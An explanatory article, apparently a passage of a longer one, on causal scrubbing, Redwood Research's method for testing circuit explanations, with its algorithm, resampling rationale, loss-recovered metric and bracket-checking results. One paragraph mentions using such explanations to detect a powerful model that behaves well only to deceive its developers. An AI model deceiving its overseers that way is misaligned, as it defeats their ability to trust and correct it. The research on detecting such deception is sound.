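# Causal scrubbing: why few researchers used it, and how it changed the testing of interpretability hypotheses

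## How circuit explanations were checked before December 2022

Causal scrubbing is a procedure for testing a proposed explanation of how a neural network works internally. Eight researchers introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing*, a sequence of four posts from December 2022 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California. To apply it, a researcher works out which internal signals could be swapped for others without harming performance if the explanation were true, makes all those swaps at once, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. The first explanations the group tested scored worse than expected. Few other researchers adopted the method, and Redwood stopped its interpretability work within months.

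Causal scrubbing belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse engineer trained networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A programmer can check the recovered code by recompiling it and seeing whether it behaves the same, but there is no equally simple test for a claim that one part of a network looks for repeated words.

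### Activations, heads and circuits

Nearly all the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score (a logit) for coming next, then converts the logits into probabilities. The model's loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of about 0.69, and 1% gives about 4.6. Lower loss is better, and researchers usually report the average over a large body of text.

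The network computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its output. The numbers that one part produces on a given input are that part's activations. They change with the input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

Most layers of a transformer contain a set of attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP processes each token position separately, while the heads move information between positions. Each head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones. How well they match determines where the head attends, and the head copies value vectors from those positions. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total.

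The residual stream makes it possible to take such a network apart. At each position the model keeps a running vector, which begins as the embedding, the vector that represents the token. Every head and MLP reads from this vector and adds its output to it. As Elhage and colleagues stressed, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. An experimenter can therefore replace one head's term in the sum and leave the other terms alone. The sum also lets a head in layer 2 affect a head in layer 9 directly, or indirectly by changing what the heads between them write.

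These computations can be drawn as a computational graph, with a node for each computation and an edge wherever the output of one feeds into another. Researchers choose how detailed to make the graph. One may treat a whole layer as a node, while another splits each head by token position. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

The best-known circuit needs only two attention heads. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again. At B's position, a previous-token head records that the token before it was A. At the second A, an induction head attends to the position with that record and raises B's logit. So once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text, the model is more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

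### Taking a part out, or putting another value in

Most checks of circuit explanations involve changing an activation, running the rest of the network, and looking at the output. For example, a head in GPT-2 small copies the right name to the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Researchers commonly intervene on such a head in four ways.

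- Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, so that nothing arrives from it at all.
- Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over many similar sentences, so that the general signal "a name goes here" gets through but "Mary" does not.
- Resampling ablation substitutes the head's output on another sentence drawn at random from the dataset, perhaps one about Tom and Alice, so that a name gets through but one with no bearing on this sentence.
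- Activation patching substitutes the head's output on a second sentence that the experimenter has chosen, such as the same one ending "Mary gave a drink to", to see how far the prediction moves from "Mary" to "John".

Resampling ablation and activation patching are mechanically the same operation, but experimenters use resampling to remove information from a component and patching to find out what information it carries. Before Redwood argued for resampling, researchers usually knocked out components with zero or mean ablation.

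### Six arguments for induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads, part of the two-head circuit, account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used "in-context learning" to mean that a language model predicts better the further it has read into a text. They measured this effect as the gap in loss between the 50th token and the 500th, and gave six lines of argument for their hypothesis, drawing on 34 models.

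Two of the arguments linking induction heads to in-context learning came from training. Both appeared in the same narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, when the gap in loss between early and late tokens in the context rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). One-layer models, which cannot form the two-head circuit, never showed the jump. The team then changed the architecture so that each position's key could include information from the previous token, which lets even a one-layer model do induction. With this change, one-layer models also learned in context, and deeper models did so earlier.

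The third argument in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" was ablation, which the paper described as by far its strongest evidence where it was available. Zero-ablating heads one at a time in small models without MLPs suggested that almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. The paper had no ablations for its full-scale models, because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size. The ablations it reported removed a head's contribution to what later heads copied but kept its contribution to where those heads attended. A previous-token head works by steering where the induction head attends, so these ablations should leave most of its effect in place.

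The other three arguments were looser. The team showed heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also either translated between English, French and German or matched abstract patterns. They explained the mechanism from the weights of small models, and they extrapolated from small models to large ones.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence that induction heads supply the majority of in-context learning as "strong, causal" in small attention-only models and "medium, correlational" in large ones. They also acknowledged that a shared cause, such as the model gaining the ability to combine layers, might have produced both the heads and the improvement in in-context learning.

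A comment published alongside the paper came closer to what Redwood would do later. Adam Scherlis, a researcher at Redwood, described a replication on two-layer attention-only transformers in which his colleagues overwrote a head's attention scores with those of an idealised head and compared the resulting loss with the loss from ablating the head. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the difference in loss. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact "A B ... A" matches) recovered about 65%, and extending the rule to longer matches added another 10%. The simple description of an induction head thus left about a third of the head's effect unexplained, and none of the six arguments had included a measure of that shortfall.

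### Tracing facts with noise

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to study where a model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. The method has three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers store every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and the model will probably no longer predict "Seattle". In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one clean activation at one layer and position, then measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Causal tracing is activation patching in which the second input is a noisy copy of the first.

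In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The authors concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall a subject's properties as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

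If one middle-layer MLP can store a fact such as the Space Needle's location, rewriting its weights should change the model's answer. Meng and colleagues tested this by altering a single weight matrix to make "Space Needle" retrieve "Paris". On a benchmark of 10,000 records, models edited this way gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This result supports the explanation less than it seems to, because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, which uses no theory of how the model stores facts, reached 99.6%. Meng and colleagues therefore put more weight on whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts unchanged.

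### The indirect object circuit

Redwood staff produced the most systematic checks of the period, a month before causal scrubbing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification (IOI), the task in the Mary and John sentence above. IOI became a standard test case, and researchers still use it, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the indirect object ("Mary") minus that of the subject ("John"). Across 100,000 examples, the average difference was 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

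A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and answering with the one left. "Interpretability in the Wild" describes a circuit of 26 heads, in seven classes, that does roughly this. Duplicate-token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence and make later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it. The other four classes include induction heads, which signal the repetition in a second way, and some heads that make the right answer less likely. The paper left the MLPs running as normal and did not explain them.

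To run the circuit by itself, "Interpretability in the Wild" mean-ablated every head outside it. Zero ablation had given noisy results, perhaps because later parts of a network come to rely on the average value of earlier ones. The paper averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. In every IOI sentence one name occurs twice, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated, which helps determine the answer.

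They then tested the circuit against three criteria. They called the circuit faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the whole model and $C$ is the circuit. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the whole model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test even if it omits the model's backup components. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that knocking out all the name-mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, which it calls backup name movers, replaced them. The paper therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both: for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. Testing every subset of 26 heads at every position was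 infeasible, so the paper tested a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small differences. A greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one by one to maximize the difference, found subsets where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

The minimality criterion is meant to exclude unnecessary heads from the circuit. For each head, removing it should make a clear difference, at least after some set of other heads has been removed. Every head passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

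Wang and colleagues also built a cruder circuit for comparison, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so the worse explanation scored better on faithfulness. The full circuit did better on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. They acknowledged that their circuit failed the hardest tests.

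They also used the explanation to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When an extra sentence repeated the indirect object, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, against 0.7% normally. They conceded that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

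### No common yardstick

Atticus Geiger and colleagues, mainly at Stanford, had already proposed a more general test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They pair the variables of a simple causal model with parts of the network, then perform an interchange intervention on both, copying a value from the run on one input into the run on another. If the pairing is right, the causal model and the network should still give the same output. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, the hypothesis is that a network adding three numbers starts by adding the first two. Copying the partial sum from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5 should therefore change the output from 9 to 14.

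The papers on induction heads, factual recall and IOI did not share such a test. In the December posts, Redwood Research's team complained that the field relied on "ad-hoc methods", citing the six arguments for induction heads and the edited facts. To assess a result, they wrote, a reader had to understand both the explanation and the phenomenon deeply and then use their own judgement. A grade of "medium, correlational", an editing success rate of 99.8% and a faithfulness of 87% are not on the same scale, so a reader could not use them to tell which explanation was closest to complete. Redwood's team wanted an equivalent of property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that the code must obey and software generates the test cases. They hoped it would let larger teams work on larger models without an expert having to judge each result. Two years later, *The Quest for the Right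 Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal interpretability, still reported that most studies "employ ad-hoc evaluations".

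## The causal scrubbing algorithm, December 2022

Software can generate tests for an explanation only if a researcher writes it in a form the software can read. "Some early heads detect repeated names" is too vague because it leaves out which later parts of the network use the signal and what else those parts depend on. Redwood Research therefore began by defining exactly what counts as a hypothesis.

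### What a hypothesis consists of

The definition starts from a dataset $D$ and a function $f$ that gives a number for each input. The researcher wants to explain the average of that number over the dataset, written $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$. Usually $f$ runs the model and computes its loss, so each input $x$ contains the right answer as well as what the model reads. The researcher then tries to explain why the model's loss is as low as it is. $D$ can be chosen to study one behaviour. For induction, it might contain only texts of the form "A B ... A", with "B" as the right answer.

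A hypothesis about $f$ is a triple, $h = (G, I, c)$.

- $G$ is a computational graph of the model together with its loss function. It can look different from the graph in the model's code, but it must give the same output as $f$ on every possible input.
- $I$, the interpretation, is a second and usually much simpler graph. Its nodes compute things that a person can understand, such as whether a string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
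- $c$, the correspondence, pairs each node of $I$ with a node of $G$.

The correspondence $c$ must pair each node of $I$ with a different node of $G$, and wherever $I$ has an edge between two nodes, $G$ must have an edge between their partners. Such a map is called an injective graph homomorphism. Each graph has one input node and one output node, and $c$ must pair input with input and output with output. Both graphs take the same inputs, so a researcher can run either on any item in the dataset. Under these conditions, $I$ has the same shape as some part of $G$. The nodes in that part are the "important" ones, and under the hypothesis nothing else in $G$ matters for the behaviour.

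The algorithm tests only whether inputs that give the same value at a node of $I$ are interchangeable at its counterpart in $G$. The correspondence does not specify how the model encodes that value, so a researcher can pair a head with "the input is even" without knowing which numbers in the head's output stand for "even". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a later study of circuit scores, illustrates the test with the even-number case, in which causal scrubbing could insert the node's activation from a different even input and the output should not change. The same swaps would equally well test the claim that the node detects odd numbers, because both claims sort the inputs into the same two groups.

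The interpretation $I$ does not have to solve the task perfectly. If the model follows a rule of thumb that sometimes fails, $I$ should contain that rule, and the hypothesis then implies that the model makes mistakes on the inputs where the rule fails.

### Rewriting the model's graph

$G$ only has to produce the same outputs as $f$, so researchers can redraw the model's graph to suit what they want to claim. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the December posts by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the most common ways of doing this. If two later parts of the model use a head's output for different purposes, a researcher can draw the head twice and pair each copy with its own node of $I$. If several heads jointly compute one feature, the researcher can merge them into a single node. If a feature is supposed to occupy only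 certain directions in a head's output, the researcher can write the output as the sum of a component in those directions and a remainder, and claim that only the first matters.

The most elaborate rewrite separates what a researcher thinks a component computes from whatever else it computes:

$$\text{output}(x) = \phi(x) + \big(\text{output}(x) - \phi(x)\big)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the researcher's estimate of the component's output on input $x$, and the term in brackets is the residual, the estimate's error. The equation holds for any $\phi$, because $\phi$ cancels out. The researcher then claims that only the estimate matters, so the algorithm can take the residual from a different input. Suppose the theory is that a head outputs twice the share of opening brackets in a string. On a string where half the brackets are opening ones, the estimate is 1.0. If the head really outputs 1.1, the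 residual is 0.1. Replacing it with a residual of −0.2 from another string changes the head's output to 0.8. Such swaps have little effect on the loss when the estimate is good, but they raise it when the estimate is poor, because the residual then contains information that the model needs. The rewrite is especially useful for quantities that vary continuously, because the algorithm otherwise swaps activations only between inputs on which the quantity is exactly equal.

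Splitting off an error term also lets researchers handle polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. They can write such a neuron's contribution as one term for each feature plus a term for the interference between them, and claim that the interference does not matter. The algorithm then replaces the interference term with its value on another, randomly chosen input. This moves the interference errors to different examples, but their average effect on the loss should stay about the same. If the model compensates for these errors, however, the swap will break that compensation and increase the loss.

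A lookup table that lists the model's output for every possible input also computes $f$, so it qualifies as a $G$, although it has nothing to do with how the model works. Causal scrubbing checks whether an interpretation is faithful, but it doesn't rule out unenlightening ones. In their draft, Chan and colleagues called the rewriting step "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach".

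### A worked example

A toy model from the main post shows which swaps a hypothesis permits. The model takes three numbers as input, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. Nodes A, B and C each receive all three, node D combines their outputs into an answer, and the loss compares that answer with a True or False label. The hypothesis is that A checks whether $z_1 > 3$, B checks whether $z_2 > 3$, D checks whether at least one of these is true, and C and $z_3$ play no role. The interpretation therefore has nodes A′, B′ and D′, which compute these three checks exactly.

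The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label True. Both 5 and 8 are greater than 3, so A′ is true on both inputs, and if the hypothesis is right, A's two activations should be interchangeable. An experimenter can therefore run the model on (5, 6, 7) but give D the activation that A produces on (8, 0, 4). The same swap would be invalid at B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. Swapping D's whole activation would be valid, since D′ is true on both inputs.

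The experimenter can also randomise everything that should not matter under the hypothesis. A should depend only on the first number, so the experimenter can swap the 0 and the 4 that came with the 8 for the second and third numbers of any other input. A might now run on (8, 9, 1). B should depend only on the second number, so it keeps the 6 and might run on (2, 6, 5). C can run on any input, such as (0, 3, 1). Node D then combines three activations from three different inputs. If the hypothesis is right, D should still output True and the loss should barely change.

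Suppose the hypothesis is wrong, and A checks whether $z_1 + z_3 > 10$. The swap with (8, 0, 4) would not reveal the mistake, because 5 + 7 and 8 + 4 are both 12. If the third number were randomised to 1, A would change from true to false, because 8 + 1 is only 9. On (5, 6, 7), D's answer would still be right, because 6 is greater than 3 and B's check passes. On an input like (5, 2, 7), where B's check fails, D would give the wrong answer and the loss would rise. The algorithm therefore makes its swaps on many inputs and averages the results.

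### The recursion

The algorithm automates these swaps, working back from the output towards the input. Each time it needs an activation, it finds the inputs the hypothesis allows as sources for a replacement, picks one at random, and does the same for everything that feeds into the replacement. In the simplified code below, a node's parents are the nodes whose outputs it reads.

```
scrub(n, x):                     # n: a node of I;  x: a reference input
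    if n is the input node: return x
    r = random input from D
    for each parent p of c(n) in G:
        if p is the partner of some parent m of n:      # important
            x2 = random input from D with m(x2) = m(x)
            value[p] = scrub(m, x2)
        else:                                           # unimportant
            value[p] = activation of p on r
    return the output of c(n), computed from value

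result = average of scrub(output node of I, x) over random x from D
```

In the toy case, suppose the reference input is again (5, 6, 7) with the label True. To compute the loss, the program needs the label, which must stay True, and D's answer. For D it can draw any input on which D′ is true, such as (8, 0, 4), which then becomes the reference for everything that feeds into D. A′ is true on (8, 0, 4), so for A the program draws another input whose first number is greater than 3, say (6, 1, 2). B′ is false on (8, 0, 4), so for B the program must draw an input whose second number is at most 3, say (7, 2, 9). B's check was true on the original input and is now false, which is consistent with the hypothesis because D needs only one of the two checks to succeed. Finally, the program keeps the 6 for A and the 2 for B, and randomises the other numbers that A and B read and everything that C reads,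 so only the label remains from the original input.

The average over many such runs is the scrubbed expectation, $E_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, D)$. If the hypothesis is accurate, this average should be close to the model's ordinary average, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$. The authors proposed the gap between the two as a reasonable proxy for faithfulness, by which they meant how well the hypothesis matches the real reasons for the model's behaviour.

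The program draws one random input, `r`, for all the unimportant parents of a node. The authors considered drawing a separate one for each parent, which would make the test harsher by destroying any relationship between the parents' values. They decided against it partly because the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph. For example, an attention layer would get one random input if it were drawn as a single node and twelve if it were drawn as twelve heads. They also wanted the inputs to stay "somewhat reasonable", with at least some of the correlations found in real data, though they were not sure which ones matter. A researcher who wants a different rule can get it by redrawing the graph.

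### One copy of the input for every path

In an ordinary run of a network, each node has one activation, and every later node that takes it as input gets the same value. In causal scrubbing, those values can differ. If a head in layer 0 feeds two heads in layer 1, the algorithm visits it twice, once for each, and can compute it on a different input each time. This is equivalent to running the network as a tree, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input and of each node on the way. The authors called this the treeified model. Their code never builds the tree, which could be enormous, but recurses through it path by path.

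Treeification lets a researcher make claims about routes as well as components. For example, a researcher might claim that the layer 0 head matters to one of the layer 1 heads but not the other. The algorithm can then scramble the head's output along one route while preserving its meaning along the other. Treeification also lets a single scrubbed run combine many inputs. For the most detailed hypothesis tested on the bracket-checking model, one run combined up to 51 inputs.

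The algorithm also makes all these replacements in the same run, because networks often contain redundant components that separate replacements can miss. Suppose three heads compute the same thing and the model goes with the majority. Swapping any one head's activation never changes the output, so a hypothesis that all three heads are irrelevant would pass three separate tests but fail when the experimenter swaps all three together. The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are a real example of such redundancy.

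Combining the swaps also yields a single number for the whole explanation. One of the authors later considered, in a comment under Redwood Research's main post, whether something simpler than the recursive algorithm would have been enough, and concluded that it would not. The author saw this number as the method's main contribution and saw no way to get it without applying every intervention at once.

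### How random the swaps are

Replacements can be chosen in many ways that respect a hypothesis, but the algorithm's choice among them is not arbitrary. Chan and colleagues proved that, of all the ways to assign inputs to the copies in the treeified model that preserve what the hypothesis requires, the algorithm picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability.

The theorem rests on a lemma that the swaps preserve, for each node of the interpretation, the joint distribution of the values that arrive from its parents. In the toy case, each combination of true and false from the two checks that feed D′ occurs exactly as often in scrubbed runs as in the dataset. This is the only constraint. The proof works back from the output one node at a time. The algorithm chooses what feeds a node based only on the value that the node must have. Given that value, the choice is independent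 of everything else in the tree, which makes the entropy as large as the constraint allows.

Suppose that in the toy case each of the three numbers is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 7, independently of the others, and that the label is always correct. An ordinary run draws three numbers, or 9 bits of randomness, and gives the same three to A, B and C. A scrubbed run draws nine independent numbers, or 27 bits, and gives three to each node. The only relationship left is the one named in the hypothesis, that the label is True exactly when A's first number or B's second number is greater than 3. The scrubbed run therefore measures how well the model would do if it could use the structure in the hypothesis and no other structure in the data.

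### Why the algorithm resamples

All of the algorithm's swaps are resampling ablations, because its developers argued that neither zero nor mean ablation tests the claim researchers usually want to make.

Redwood Research proposed that when researchers say a head does not matter for some behaviour, they mean that the head's output contains no information about the current input that is relevant to the task. The behaviour may still depend on the general character of the output, such as its typical size. Researchers can't mean that the model does not use the output at all, because replacing the output of nearly any head in a real model with huge numbers would wreck the model's output. Resampling tests the proposed meaning by inserting an activation that has the usual properties of that head's activations but no connection to the right answer.

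Zero and mean ablation also change the general character of the output. The authors thought this could cause problems in three ways. One is that the substituted value may be unlike anything the network has processed. For example, if a head's outputs are spread around a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle, and training has not determined how later layers respond to a value there.

The measured effect of mean ablation can also be an accident. The write-up gives the example of a model that predicts a quantity and happens to give larger answers when one module's output is set to its mean, even though the module carries no relevant information. Mean ablation then makes the model worse on data where it tends to guess too high, so the module looks useful, and better on data where it tends to guess too low. Swapping in random real activations avoids both errors.

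The authors' last objection was that a constant value removes variation on which the model may depend. Their example was a network trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. The network has three modules, M1, M2 and M3. It normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout switches M2 off, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If an experimenter sets M2 to zero (or to its mean, if the mean is zero), the network switches to M3, as it learned to in training. Its performance hardly falls, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that M2 was irrelevant. If the experimenter instead inserts M2's activation from another input, the network keeps using M2, which now carries the wrong information, and does much worse. The authors conceded that the example was somewhat unrealistic, but the same mistake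 is easy to make with any network that has backup components.

Replacing a head's output with a constant can also make an irrelevant head look important. Suppose a head outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, and the next layer squares this value. The result is always 1, so the layer gets no information about the input from the head. Resampling leaves the result at 1 and correctly shows no effect, but mean ablation inserts 0, which changes the result to 0. More generally, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablated layers, explained, mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many different activations. The study called resampling probably the most principled of the common options, though more complicated to implement, and listed as an advantage that researchers can control what the ablation removes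 by choosing which inputs to sample from.

Resampling inserts only activations that the model really produces, but a scrubbed run that draws on dozens of inputs can combine activations that never occur together. In that sense, it too can take a model outside its normal operation.

### Loss recovered

The scrubbed expectation is an average loss, and a loss of, say, 0.5 means little by itself. Chan and colleagues converted it into a percentage with two reference points:

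$$\text{loss recovered} = 100\% \times \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the original model's loss, and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after all the swaps. $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers among the inputs, which makes the model's outputs unrelated to the answers. A hypothesis scores 100% if $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ equals $L_{\text{model}}$ and 0% if it equals $L_{\text{shuffled}}$. The score can be negative, and it can exceed 100% if the swaps happen to improve the model.

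Shuffled answers are a worse baseline than uninformed guesses. Suppose a model answers True-or-False questions correctly, with 99% confidence every time, on data where half the answers are True. Its average loss is about 0.01. Shuffling its answers makes half of them wrong and raises the average loss to about 2.31. A model that answered "50%" every time would have a loss of 0.69, so it would recover about 70% of the loss under the formula.

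Chan and colleagues chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why a model makes its particular guesses. Having no explanation corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's inputs and outputs are unrelated, and scrubbing under that hypothesis gives exactly the shuffled loss. Recovering 70% of the loss therefore does not mean that researchers understand 70% of the model's behavior. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that the percentage had little meaning as a fraction and wrote that it served mainly to compare losses across experiments.

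They also compared average losses instead of checking whether the scrubbed model gives the same output as the original on each input. Some of what a model does is noise, and an input-by-input comparison would require a hypothesis to account for the noise too. By that standard, a researcher would have to explain the outputs of a network with random weights.

### The computing cost

Giving every path its own inputs makes the test require much more computation. The program calculates each of a node's parents separately, and if two nodes share a parent, it computes that parent twice. Suppose an interpretation has ten layers of two nodes, and every node reads both nodes in the layer below. An ordinary run would compute 20 nodes, but the recursion makes 2 calls for the top layer, 4 for the next, and so on up to 1,024 for the bottom one, or 2,046 in all. With twenty such layers, it would make about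 two million.

In the comments under Redwood Research's main post, a reply to a question about speed confirmed that the compute required grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation in the worst case, and mentioned several efforts to fix the problem. Only the interpretation's own nodes cause this growth. The program can compute all the unimportant parents of a node in one ordinary run on a single random input, so a crude hypothesis about a large model takes fairly little compute to test, but a detailed one does not. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gave this as the reason causal scrubbing was impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses. Researchers can avoid much of the computation by claiming only which paths matter, and nothing about what the nodes represent. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) pointed out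 that such an experiment needs just two inputs.

### What the authors hoped for

Causal scrubbing was intended for constant use while researchers worked out an explanation, not only for a final check. Because the swaps follow mechanically from the hypothesis, nobody has to design a new ablation for each new idea. In the toy case, a researcher might first claim only that the model's answer depends on whether either of the first two numbers exceeds 3. That claim permits few swaps and is easy to satisfy. The researcher could then add that A performs one of the checks and B the other, which permits more swaps, and see how much the score falls. A large drop would mean the new detail is wrong or incomplete.

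They also hoped to automate the search for explanations. An optimisation algorithm could use a numerical score to find the best hypothesis in a set, and the team had already done some work of this kind. A variant they called generalized causal scrubbing would make such searches easier. A hypothesis would assign each swap a probability instead of permitting or forbidding it, and gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, could then adjust the probabilities. The variant still had conceptual problems, such as how to combine two hypotheses into one. They also suggested training AI models to write explanations that score well and that people can understand.

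Their larger ambitions were in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. They thought a standard test would be especially valuable if there were a rush of big interpretability projects just before the deployment of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. But they also thought the behaviour of large networks might have no explanation that a person could follow, or none that anyone could find in practice. They were therefore interested largely in uses where a computer manipulates an explanation and nobody needs to understand it.

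They gave three such uses. The first was in work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, a problem ARC called eliciting latent knowledge. Some of ARC's proposed solutions would search for something like a causal scrubbing hypothesis and use its properties in training the model. The second was catching a powerful model that behaves well only to deceive its developers. Developers could search for an explanation of why it acts like a weaker model that they trust, and the structure of that explanation might reveal the deception. The third was relaxed adversarial training, which aims to prevent bad behaviour too rare to find by sampling inputs. This training needs a mechanical way to judge arguments that a model's internals would lead to such behaviour, and they thought an improved causal scrubbing might provide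 one.

ARC's influence also explains why the authors did not regard a high score as proof. ARC was developing "heuristic explanations", arguments that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it and that later arguments can overturn. The authors thought explanations of neural networks would have to be of this kind. They still expected causal scrubbing to be a big part of their future interpretability work, and were optimistic that it would extend to larger models and more complex behaviours.

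## The first results: bracket checking, induction heads and indirect objects

Redwood Research first tried the algorithm on explanations that already existed. In December 2022, it published the method with results for two small transformers. One classifies strings of brackets, and the other is a language model with induction heads. A test of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small appeared in a comment on a post about that circuit.

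### A transformer that checks brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket after it and no closing brackets are left over, so "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not. The team had trained a transformer to classify strings as balanced or unbalanced, using 100,000 strings of up to 40 brackets. It has three layers with two attention heads each, and every position can attend to positions on either side. The model gives its answer at a marker placed before the first bracket, so information computed at other positions has to reach that marker to affect the answer.

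The team tested the bracket-checking model only on randomly generated strings, 26% of them balanced. On these it was right 99.99% of the time, with a loss of 0.0003. They left out a set of strings designed to fool such models, because the model did poorly on them and it is easier to explain something a model actually does.

In earlier, unpublished work, the team had analyzed the model by hand and concluded that it uses roughly the algorithm a programmer might write. For each position $i$, the model computes $p_i$, the proportion of opening brackets from $i$ to the end of the string. It then applies two tests.

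- The count test asks whether $p_1 = 0.5$, which means that the whole string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- The horizon test asks whether $p_i \le 0.5$ at every position, which means that, reading from the right, opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones read so far.

A balanced string passes both the count test and the horizon test. For "())(", the proportions of open brackets from each position to the end of the string are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The string passes the count test but fails the horizon test at its final bracket, an open bracket that is never closed.

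The team also had a theory about where each step happens. They numbered layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the last layer. Head 0.0 attends about equally to every bracket from its own position to the end of the string. It writes in one direction for opening brackets and in nearly the opposite direction for closing ones, so its total output reflects $p_i$. The MLPs of the first two layers turn the proportions into pass or fail results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test to the marker, and head 2.1 checks every position for a horizon failure and writes the result there too.

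### What the plot showed and what the score added

Before scrubbing, the team checked this account with an attribution plot. For each string, they estimated how far heads 2.0 and 2.1 each pushed the answer towards "balanced", and plotted one estimate against the other. If each head performed its own test perfectly, the strings would form four distinct clusters, one for each combination of passing and failing the two tests.

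In the plot, balanced strings and strings that failed only the count test fell where the explanation predicted, but strings that failed only the horizon test did not. Head 2.0 should not have pushed these towards "unbalanced", yet it did so for about half of them. Head 2.1 sometimes pushed strings that failed both tests towards "balanced". The explanation was evidently wrong somewhere, but the plot could not show how much of the model's performance depended on the errors.

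The first scrubbed hypothesis covered only what the three heads send directly to the output. For each reference string, the algorithm took the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 from two random strings that matched it on the count test. It took head 2.1's output from a random string that matched it on the horizon test, and everything else from any random string. The loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.52. Shuffling the model's answers gave a baseline loss of 4.30, so the hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss.

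The plot had also shown that head 2.0 tended to push the model towards "unbalanced" on strings that have equal numbers of both brackets but begin with a closing one. The team therefore changed the claim so that heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked for an opening bracket at the start as well as for equal numbers. The algorithm could no longer insert an activation from one of these strings when the reference string was balanced, which ought to help. It could now do so when the reference string failed the test, which would hurt if these strings produced only weak signs of imbalance.

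The researchers could not tell from the plot which effect would be larger, but the test settled the question. The scrubbed model's loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65 on balanced strings and from 0.25 to 0.18 on unbalanced strings, and the total score rose to 93%.

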